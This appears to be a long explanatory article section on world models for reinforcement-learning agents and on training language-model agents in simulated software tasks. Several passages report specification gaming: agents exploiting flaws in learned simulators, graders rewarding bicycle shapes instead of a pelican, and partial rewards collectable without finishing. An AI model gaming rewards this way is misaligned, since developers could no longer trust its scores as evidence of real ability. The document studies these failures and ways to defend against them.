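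SimPLe's advantage over agents without a world model depended on how those agents were tuned and how much real play was allowed. In more than half of the 26 games, SimPLe needed less than half as many real steps as Rainbow to reach the same score. After other researchers retuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, each agent was ahead in 13 games. Kaiser and colleagues also found that SimPLe's lead over PPO had disappeared by 500,000 real steps.

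### Later agents

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapted MuZero to the two-hour limit. MuZero learns its model from rewards, values and search results, which provide little information when data are scarce. The paper's agent, EfficientZero, also trains the model so that each hidden state it predicts matches the one computed from the real next screen.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which practises on compressed descriptions of screens instead of pixels. Its imagined episodes last 16 steps, and a critic estimates the rewards after that. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, which generates full screens by diffusion. This method, common in image generators, starts with random noise and removes it in stages.

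| Agent | Use of the world model | Real frames per game | Games | Mean human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Planning | 20 billion | 57 | 50.0 |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Planning | 200 million | 57 | 21.7 |
| SimPLe | Practice | 410,000 | 26 | 0.33 |
| EfficientZero | Planning | 400,000 | 26 | 1.94 |
| DreamerV3 | Practice | 400,000 | 26 | 1.10 |
| DIAMOND | Practice | 400,000 | 26 | 1.46 |

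MuZero Reanalyze is a version of MuZero that searches old games again with its latest network to learn more from each one. The SimPLe, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND scores come from Alonso and colleagues' comparison, and EfficientZero's comes from its paper's abstract.

A few very high scores raise these means. DIAMOND outscored the human reference in only 11 of the 26 games, and its interquartile mean was 0.64. EfficientZero's median was 1.09, slightly above the 0.96 that Ye and colleagues give for DQN after 500 times as much play. But Hafner and colleagues point out that EfficientZero also resets levels early to make its data more varied, so its score is hard to compare with the others.

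An agent can also learn a lot from two hours of play without a world model. BBF, which doesn't practise in a learned simulator, had an IQM of 0.84 in Feigenbaum and colleagues' tests, above DIAMOND's 0.64. Imagined episodes contain no new facts about the game, because the model learned everything from the same recordings. They can still help by estimating what would have followed from actions the agent didn't take, if the model generalises correctly.

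### Small objects and uncertain futures

A learned simulator can predict almost every pixel correctly and still be useless for training an agent. In Pong, the ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely changes the picture's average error. Kaiser and colleagues therefore ignored errors below a threshold in each pixel, so that the simulator would be trained less on perfecting the background. This didn't always work. *Simulated Policy Learning in Video Models* (Kaiser and Erhan, 2019) reports that bullets tended to disappear in Atlantis and Battlezone.

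Alonso and colleagues compared DIAMOND's model with that of IRIS, an earlier agent that represents each screen as a small set of symbols. IRIS's simulation of Asterix sometimes turned an enemy into a reward and back within a few frames, which gives an agent training in it contradictory feedback about what to touch. DIAMOND's model kept the objects consistent, and DIAMOND scored 3,699 on the real game, compared with 854 for IRIS. The two agents learn their policies in similar ways, so the better model probably explains much of the difference.

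The model also has to represent chance. Even a deterministic game can look random to a model that gets only the last four screens. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same after each group of opponents is defeated, but the next group varies. A model trained to predict the single most accurate picture may blend the possible next screens into a blurry image that could never occur in the game. SimPLe and DIAMOND instead generate one possible outcome at a time. A simulator that generates varied outcomes can still produce too much or too little variation, and the learned simulators that Barsainyan and colleagues tested underestimated how much the real game varied.

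### How errors add up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chances of getting through 15 steps and 100 steps without an error are:

0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, an imagined episode of 15 steps (one second of Atari play) has about an 86% chance of containing no errors. For an episode of 100 steps, the chance falls to about 37%. Raising it to 86% would require the model to be right 99.85% of the time at each step.

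Real errors are not independent, because a wrong prediction becomes part of the input for the next one. The resulting screen may be unlike anything in the recordings, which makes further errors more likely. Some errors are harmless, however, such as a wrong digit in the displayed score. Accuracy also varies between games. Kaiser and Erhan found that SimPLe's predictions could be nearly perfect for up to 50 steps in Pong, Freeway and Breakout.

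### When the policy exploits the model

Training a policy inside a model makes the model's errors more harmful, because training favours whatever earns the most predicted reward. If the model overestimates the reward for some actions and underestimates it for others, the policy shifts towards the overestimated ones. This is called model exploitation. It resembles the loophole in Q*bert, except that this loophole exists only in the learned simulator and earns nothing in the real game.

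In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a scene from Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. The agent exploited flaws in the model by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With the least random version of the model, it survived for about 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player acting at random.

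Making the model's predictions more random made this trick less reliable. With a suitable amount of randomness, the agent survived for only 918 time steps in the model but 1,092 in the real game. A high score in the model is therefore poor evidence of a good policy, and can even suggest a bad one.

### The usual defences

The simplest way to keep errors from accumulating is to make imagined episodes short and start them from real recorded moments. In SimPLe, episodes of 25 steps worked about as well as episodes of 50, and episodes of 100 were slightly worse. In the game Seaquest, the agent did much worse with episodes of 1,000 steps that didn't start from randomly chosen recorded moments. Short episodes make the agent rely on its value estimates for anything that happens later, and those estimates may also be wrong.

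EfficientZero reduces a different kind of error by predicting the total reward over several steps. In Pong, it may be clear that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but not exactly when the opponent will score. A model that predicts each step's reward separately can put the lost point on the wrong step or fail to predict it at all. The total over the next several steps is easier to predict.

Another defence is an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. In a 2018 method by Thanard Kurutach and colleagues, the program picks a model at random for each simulated step. If one model out of five wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for an action and the others predict 0, the error adds only 0.2 to the policy's average reward for that action. Later methods subtract a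 penalty from the reward when the models' predictions differ.

An ensemble doesn't help much when all its members make the same mistake. Alonso and colleagues trained a version of DIAMOND's model on 87 hours of recordings from the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, and the model wrongly let players jump again in mid-air. The recordings contained many ordinary jumps but too few mid-air attempts to show that a second jump has no effect. Every model in an ensemble trained on those recordings could make this mistake.

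Fresh data from the real game can correct a learned simulator that wrongly allows a double jump. A policy that has learned to double jump will try it in the real game and fail, and the recording of that failure becomes training data for the simulator. The same loop helps a DQN agent discover which actions it overrates. The loop works only if the agent can keep returning to the real task.

### Learning from a frozen model

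*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tests how good the models are without this correction. Five agents first trained on Pong in the usual way, alternating between real play and imagined practice. Each final world model was then frozen, and a new policy was trained from scratch inside it. The table shows average scores in the real game, where −21 is the lowest possible.

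| Agent | Policy trained alongside the model | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of these agents had learned to play Pong well, but no new policy trained in their models learned to do the same. The researchers repeated the test on all 26 Atari 100k games with every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed too much computing. The new policies did worse in 22 or 23 games for three of the agents, and in all 26 for STORM. The results come from one training run per agent, but such large and consistent drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

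The images the models generated suggest one reason. The simulated games looked consistent when the agent's original policy was in control. When the researchers let an unrelated Pong policy play inside the models, balls disappeared or changed direction without hitting anything, and one model failed to respond properly to actions. Each model seems to have been accurate mainly for the kind of play its own agent produced. A new policy plays differently, especially at first, so it can reach situations that the training data barely covered, as the passive agents did in the tandem experiments.

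The researchers suggest that a world model that keeps learning alongside the policy may not have to be a reliable simulator, as long as it produces useful variations on the agent's current play and new recordings correct its errors. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies keep practising. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was affected less, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady pattern. Fresh data therefore explain only part of the difference.

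In another experiment, adding a training penalty for errors in the pixels around the ball also helped. For four of the five models, policies trained on the resulting pictures improved by 6 to 12 points, but even the best policy still lost slightly more points than it won.

### Minecraft from recordings alone

DreamerV3 learned entirely from its own play to find diamonds in Minecraft, a game of digging and building in a randomly generated world. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found one within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's 20 steps a second. Getting a diamond requires a long series of tasks, from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe, and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

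Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the agent's own play. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings of people who were paid to play. It trained in three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The program added a policy that imitated the players and a network that predicted rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting a log or crafting a tool.
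3. The policy practised in imagined episodes that started from moments in the recordings, while the world model stayed frozen.

The agent then played 1,000 real games of an hour each and was guided through the tasks in order. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a model trained on large amounts of text and images, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the learned simulator also made Dreamer 4 succeed more often and more quickly than its own imitation policy.

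Differences in data and training help explain why Dreamer 4's policy did well when policies trained inside frozen Pong models did badly. Dreamer 4's model had over a thousand times as many hours of data as the Pong models, which had two hours, and its data came from many different players. The policy also started by imitating those players, and a penalty kept it close to their behaviour during practice. It was therefore less likely than a policy trained from scratch to reach situations where the model was wrong.

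As another precaution against exploitation, the researchers trained the world model on a random sample of all the recordings, rather than on the successful attempts they gave the imitation policy. A model trained mainly on successes might predict that nearly every attempt succeeds.

Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can improve at a long task without any real experience of its own. The agent learned from its own actions, with the model predicting their consequences. When the policy overrates an action, this imagined practice can correct the mistake much as real play would if the model's predictions are right, but can strengthen it if they are wrong. Hafner and colleagues describe their model as far from a complete copy of Minecraft and suggest adding small amounts of corrective data from real play. The agent's success rate was 0.7%, so there is much room for improvement.

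### Generated worlds as training grounds

Hafner and colleagues tested several learned simulators by having a player attempt 16 Minecraft tasks in them, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, five in Oasis, a large model, and none in Lucid. In Oasis, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model avoided this, but it used only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

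A model like this needs recordings of the game it imitates, but most of the recordings don't have to include the player's actions. Training Dreamer 4's model with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video gave 85% of the improvement on one measure of picture accuracy that actions for all the hours gave. The model could also predict the effects of actions fairly well in two parts of Minecraft where it had video but no actions. This makes internet video a plausible source of training data for more general models.

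Genie 3 generates a much wider range of scenes. But as of September 2025, Hafner and colleagues judged that such models still simulated the exact physics of objects and the rules of games poorly, which limited their value for training agents. Many also needed several GPUs to run a single scene in real time. Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, too few controls for a game like Minecraft.

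DeepMind has nevertheless begun using Genie 3 to train agents. In November 2025, it announced that SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games, could pursue goals in newly generated Genie 3 worlds and improve there through its own experience. Some of that improvement could come from learning to exploit errors in the generated worlds. A stronger test would compare agents with and without this training in an ordinary game or on a robot.

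Dreamer 4 passed this kind of test because its imagined practice improved its play in real Minecraft, while the frozen Pong models mostly failed theirs in 2026. Each model simulated an existing game. A world generated from a written description has no original to correct it against, so developers who want to train agents in it have to choose a real task and check whether practice in the generated world improves performance on that task.

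## Simulated software tasks for language-model agents

A simulator for programming or office work can often run the real software, whereas a generated world may get its physics wrong. Developers put the software in a container, an isolated set of files and programs that a computer can start afresh for every attempt. In other cases, they build a mock website or calendar. A language model works on a task in this environment, and a program called a grader or verifier scores the result.

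Most of the terms used for Atari carry over:

| Term | Atari | Software task |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | One game | One attempt at a task, often called a rollout |
| Observation | The screen | The instructions and the output of earlier commands |
| Action | A joystick position | A command, a tool call or an answer |
| Reward | A change in score | The grader's score, often 1 or 0 at the end |
| Saved state | A copy of the emulator's memory | A copy of the container and of the conversation so far |

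A step here is a whole command or tool call. A model writes each one as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some papers treat each token as a step instead.

### The interface and the scale

OpenEnv is an open-source interface for such environments. Its maintainers describe three basic calls in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). reset() starts an episode; step() submits an action and returns an observation, a reward and whether the episode has ended; and state() reports the current state. In the word game Wordle, for example, an action is a five-letter guess, and the observation shows which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. A calendar environment needs different actions, but the training program makes the same three calls.

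None of these calls loads an earlier state, so a learner that uses only these calls has online access, even if a developer could copy the underlying container.

NVIDIA reports in a developer guide that it trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 graders and 37 datasets, generating about 1.2 million rollouts, or about 57,000 per grader on average. By comparison, the CoinRun agents with unlimited levels played about 2 million levels to learn a single game. However, a software task can involve many tool calls, and each one adds computation.

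NVIDIA recommends starting with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With these rewards, the square of the standard deviation is the learnability score that researchers use to choose game levels.

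### What the model already knows

An Atari agent usually begins with random play, while a language model begins with training on text about programming, calendars and many other subjects, so it can find rewards much more often. Random play would almost never open the lock with 20 positions, but a model that picks the right action 90% of the time at each position would succeed in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of attempts. A GRPO group of 20 attempts would then usually include at least one success.

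NVIDIA therefore advises using reinforcement learning when a model can already do the task sometimes but not reliably. If the model never succeeds, developers can first show it examples.

### What the grader rewards

A small change in how a task is described can make it much easier. Turing, a company that builds training environments, tested agents in a simulated calendar where they could see only part of other users' schedules. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave the exact identifiers of the calendars, and about 40% when it described them in ordinary language. The second version also requires the agent to work out which calendar the user means, so the gap reflects more than sensitivity to wording. An agent that practised only on the first version would not have to learn to identify calendars from a description.

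The grader can also reward the wrong thing. In an OpenEnv task about drawing a pelican and a bicycle with code, automatic checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. Adding a second model to judge the picture did not help, because its scores gave the first model too little useful information. The fault was in the scoring, since the drawing software worked properly, whereas the Q*bert agent exploited a bug in the game.

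Partial rewards can create the same problem. One of NVIDIA's examples for a coding agent gives 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing part of a test and 1 for completing the task. An agent could collect 0.6 on every attempt without finishing the task. The guide therefore recommends starting with a simple pass-or-fail reward and checking the scores of 50 to 100 outputs by hand before training.

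A broken grader may be harder to notice. In a project that trained a model to paint watercolours with code, a painting scored zero whenever the grader crashed or timed out. Suppose four paintings deserve 0.8 each, but the grader crashes on one. GRPO would give the other three an advantage of about 0.6 and the fourth about −1.7, even though all four are equally good. The developer fixed this by leaving failed gradings out of the group.

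### Practice compared with imitation

Language models can also learn from others' data through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce recorded answers, usually from people or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own attempts. Comparing SFT with RL isolates the effect of the data's source less well than the tandem experiment does, because the two methods also differ in how the model learns from the data.

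*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks, using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through real streets. Both methods used the same amount of computing and started from the same model, which had already received some SFT.

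The researchers then changed the rules for the test. Jacks, queens and kings, which had all counted as 10 in training, now counted as 11, 12 and 13. For navigation, "left" and "right" replaced compass directions. Another test changed the colour of the cards, and a fourth moved the routes from New York to other cities. The table shows the percentage of successes, except for the test that changed the navigation rules, where it shows the percentage of correct steps.

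| Change after training | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Different cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved performance in every test and SFT reduced it, but the benefit of RL was small in the card game with new values. The benefit also depended on feedback during an attempt. On the new rule, RL added 0.48 percentage points when the model could submit only one answer and 5.99 points when it could correct its answer up to ten times.

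RL also needed some SFT first. Without it, the original model gave long, disorganised answers, and the grader could not extract a result from them. But after too much SFT, RL could not restore performance on new rules.

#### The instructions that never changed

SFT may have done badly because its examples always used the same instructions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In one test they renamed the actions, for example using "1" for up and "2" for down. In another, the instructions gave the new names but the grader still accepted only the old ones, so a model that ignored the instructions would do well.

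The results for a Qwen model on Sokoban were:

| Training | Usual names | Numbers as names | Larger grid, two boxes | New names, old grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on actions | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT on actions, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning and actions, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

The first model learned to solve the puzzle but ignored the action names in its instructions. Because the names never changed, it had no need to use them, just as an agent has no need to look for a coin that is always at the end of a level. Varying the names fixed this. It didn't help on harder puzzles, but adding worked reasoning to the examples did.

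These results show that SFT can generalise well, but they don't show that RL is unnecessary, because the reasoning examples came from a model that had first been trained with RL on each task. The RL baseline may also have been weak, since a Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

#### How much data each method received

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another imbalance in a common type of comparison, where RL makes eight attempts at each problem while SFT sees one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the model's average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one answer per problem did worse, whether the answers came from a larger model or from the RL-trained version of the same model.

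Giving SFT about 39,000 examples, to match the number of correct attempts, nearly closed the gap with RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total, brought SFT level with RL. Hou and colleagues suggest that incorrect attempts can help, even though SFT imitates whatever it receives, because they often contain useful intermediate steps. The best mixture, with 90% of the data from the RL-trained version and 10% from the larger model, produced a higher average than RL.

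Some of the differences may reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained to imitate one of the larger model's answers per problem scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so this model probably often failed to answer in a form the grader could read.

### Keeping old abilities

A model can generalise well from a new task and still lose skills it had before. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure how much a model forgets, which is separate from how well it learns something new.

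In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured both of these in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one task and tested it on several others. The SFT examples were correct answers from a much larger Llama model. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is a small improvement.

| Training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
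|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a similar pattern with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and with a 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can in simulation. They trained dozens of models with different settings, so the result doesn't depend on one poor choice of settings for SFT.

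#### Why a model's own answers may help

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that RL forgets less because it keeps the new policy close to the old one. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which is zero when each answer has the same probability under both policies and grows as those probabilities move apart.

They illustrate the idea with a small network that looks at a handwritten digit and has to name any digit that is also even, or also odd. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network says "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2 and an odd digit otherwise. RL rewards both even answers. If it removes the odd ones and scales up the rest, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. SFT copies whatever label the data contain, which might always be "8". Both policies are now always right, but their distances from the original are:

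- RL: 0.75 log(0.75 ÷ 0.6) + 0.25 log(0.25 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.22
- SFT: 1 × log(1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.61

Discarding a policy's wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their original proportions always gives the mistake-free policy closest to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying conditions, RL converges to the closest such policy the model can represent.

A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language models. The researchers constructed SFT labels that were correct and as close as possible to the original network's answers. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

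RL preserves old skills better than SFT, but this doesn't seem to be because RL also teaches a model to avoid its wrong answers. In one experiment, a version of RL that learned only from correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while a method that learned from another model's right and wrong answers behaved more like SFT. In another, Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's explicit penalty for moving away from the original model usually didn't increase forgetting.

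The answers also have to be recent. Chen and colleagues found that a model still forgot a lot when trained on correct answers it had written before training began, but forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The Atari agents that learned from a frozen copy of themselves similarly lost skill, although at the game they were practising.

#### Doubts about distance

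Distance from the original model only partly explains forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. A small Qwen model trained on its own early answers moved 3.0 from the original and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When trained on a larger model's answers, it moved 9.2 but lost only 11.9 points. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small study that measured distance differently, compared a model trained with SFT to one that wrote its own text and learned from a teacher's corrections. The two moved almost the same distance, but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

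The choice of questions used to measure the distance may also matter, because a model could change little on one set and a lot on another. Shenfeld and colleagues use questions from the new task, which is convenient because no one can list everything the model could do before. But a mathematical bound in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) depends on the distance measured on questions from the old task.

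*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead attributes most forgetting to tokens where the model strongly predicts one word but the training data contain another. Ignoring those tokens during SFT nearly eliminated forgetting in the paper's tests. The two explanations are compatible, since a model's own answers seldom contain words to which it assigns very low probability.

Training a model on its own answers does not guarantee that it will keep its skills. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues mathematically that a model can change more than necessary if a teacher, rather than a reward, determines what it should have written. In the simplified setting of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a model trained with RL can lose an old skill when the skill becomes so rare in the model's output that small batches contain no examples of it. Mixing in old data fixes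 this and also helps SFT.

Training on examples from another model does not always cause serious forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that examples from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose way of answering was probably more similar to the large model's. The smaller Qwen model also beat the RL-trained models on a difficult science test outside its training subject.

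The advantage of RL therefore seems to come mainly from the data it produces, which other models can also learn from. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an RL-trained model's answers matched RL on both new and old tasks. As with the offline Atari agents, though, some model had to practise first to generate the data.

### Branching from the middle of a task

GRPO starts every attempt in a group from the beginning. It also gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so it penalizes a good edit to a program if the agent makes a mistake later.

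Saved states allow a more precise comparison. Suppose an agent saves the container before and after an edit, then makes eight attempts to finish the task from each state. If two attempts succeed from the first state and six from the second, the edit appears to have raised the chance of success from 25% to 75%. This estimate is rough because there are so few attempts, and the method takes a lot of computation. In a 20-step task, eight attempts from the beginning take 160 steps, while eight from the state before each step take 8 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 1,680 steps.

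Restarts are easiest when the task consists only of text, because the text so far is the whole state. VinePPO, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses restarts to estimate how promising a partly finished mathematical solution is. In a method from the same year by Zhiheng Xi and colleagues, a model starts training near the end of a correct solution and then from progressively earlier points, as Salimans and Chen's agent did in Montezuma's Revenge. ARPO, introduced by Guanting Dong and colleagues in 2025, branches after tool calls that leave the model uncertain about what to write next.

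To return a software task to an earlier state, the program has to save files, running processes and any databases along with the conversation. It can't take back an email to a real person or restore a live website that has since changed. A mock website or calendar avoids these limits because the developer controls everything the agent can affect.

### Transfer to other software

Chu and Lin test transfer by changing the rules, appearance or difficulty of a familiar task. Hou and colleagues go further by testing on different subjects, though mostly with questions to answer rather than software to operate. None of these experiments trains an agent in one application and tests it in another that works differently. Success on new calendar requests, for instance, would not show that an agent could handle an unfamiliar accounting program. A stronger test would keep some applications out of training,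 just as Procgen reserves some levels for testing.

### Language models that play Atari

Atari games can test how far general knowledge helps a model in an environment where it has not practised. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used 20 games to test models that accept text and images. Each model received written instructions, the current screen and short records of recent play. The emulator paused while the model wrote a brief thought and chose one to ten actions. Every action lasted three frames, and sticky actions were off.

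Each model played each game ten times, for 30 seconds per run. Fu and colleagues count 30 frames as one second, so a run appears to contain 900 frames, which would last 15 seconds on a real console.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the general models, and random play was consistently near the bottom. Trained PPO agents were available for 16 games and came first on 14 of them. The leading developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in November 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed.

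The pause means that slow responses can't explain the general models' results. On separate questions about recorded play, models answered 61 to 100% correctly when asked about visible objects but only 47 to 74% when asked about motion, which suggests that movement was particularly difficult for them. More reasoning did not consistently help. In one Breakout example, a model got the ball's direction wrong and then planned its moves around that mistake.

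A longer record of the game could also make play worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the full history in Breakout, it chose to do nothing for 49% of its turns in the second half of each run. When it received a short selection of recent and important moments instead, it did so for 0.7%.

The PPO agents had trained on the games they played, while the general models had only their instructions and a few seconds of experience. The comparison shows that knowing the rules of Breakout is a poor substitute for practicing it, but it doesn't test how well the general models would play after reinforcement learning on these games.
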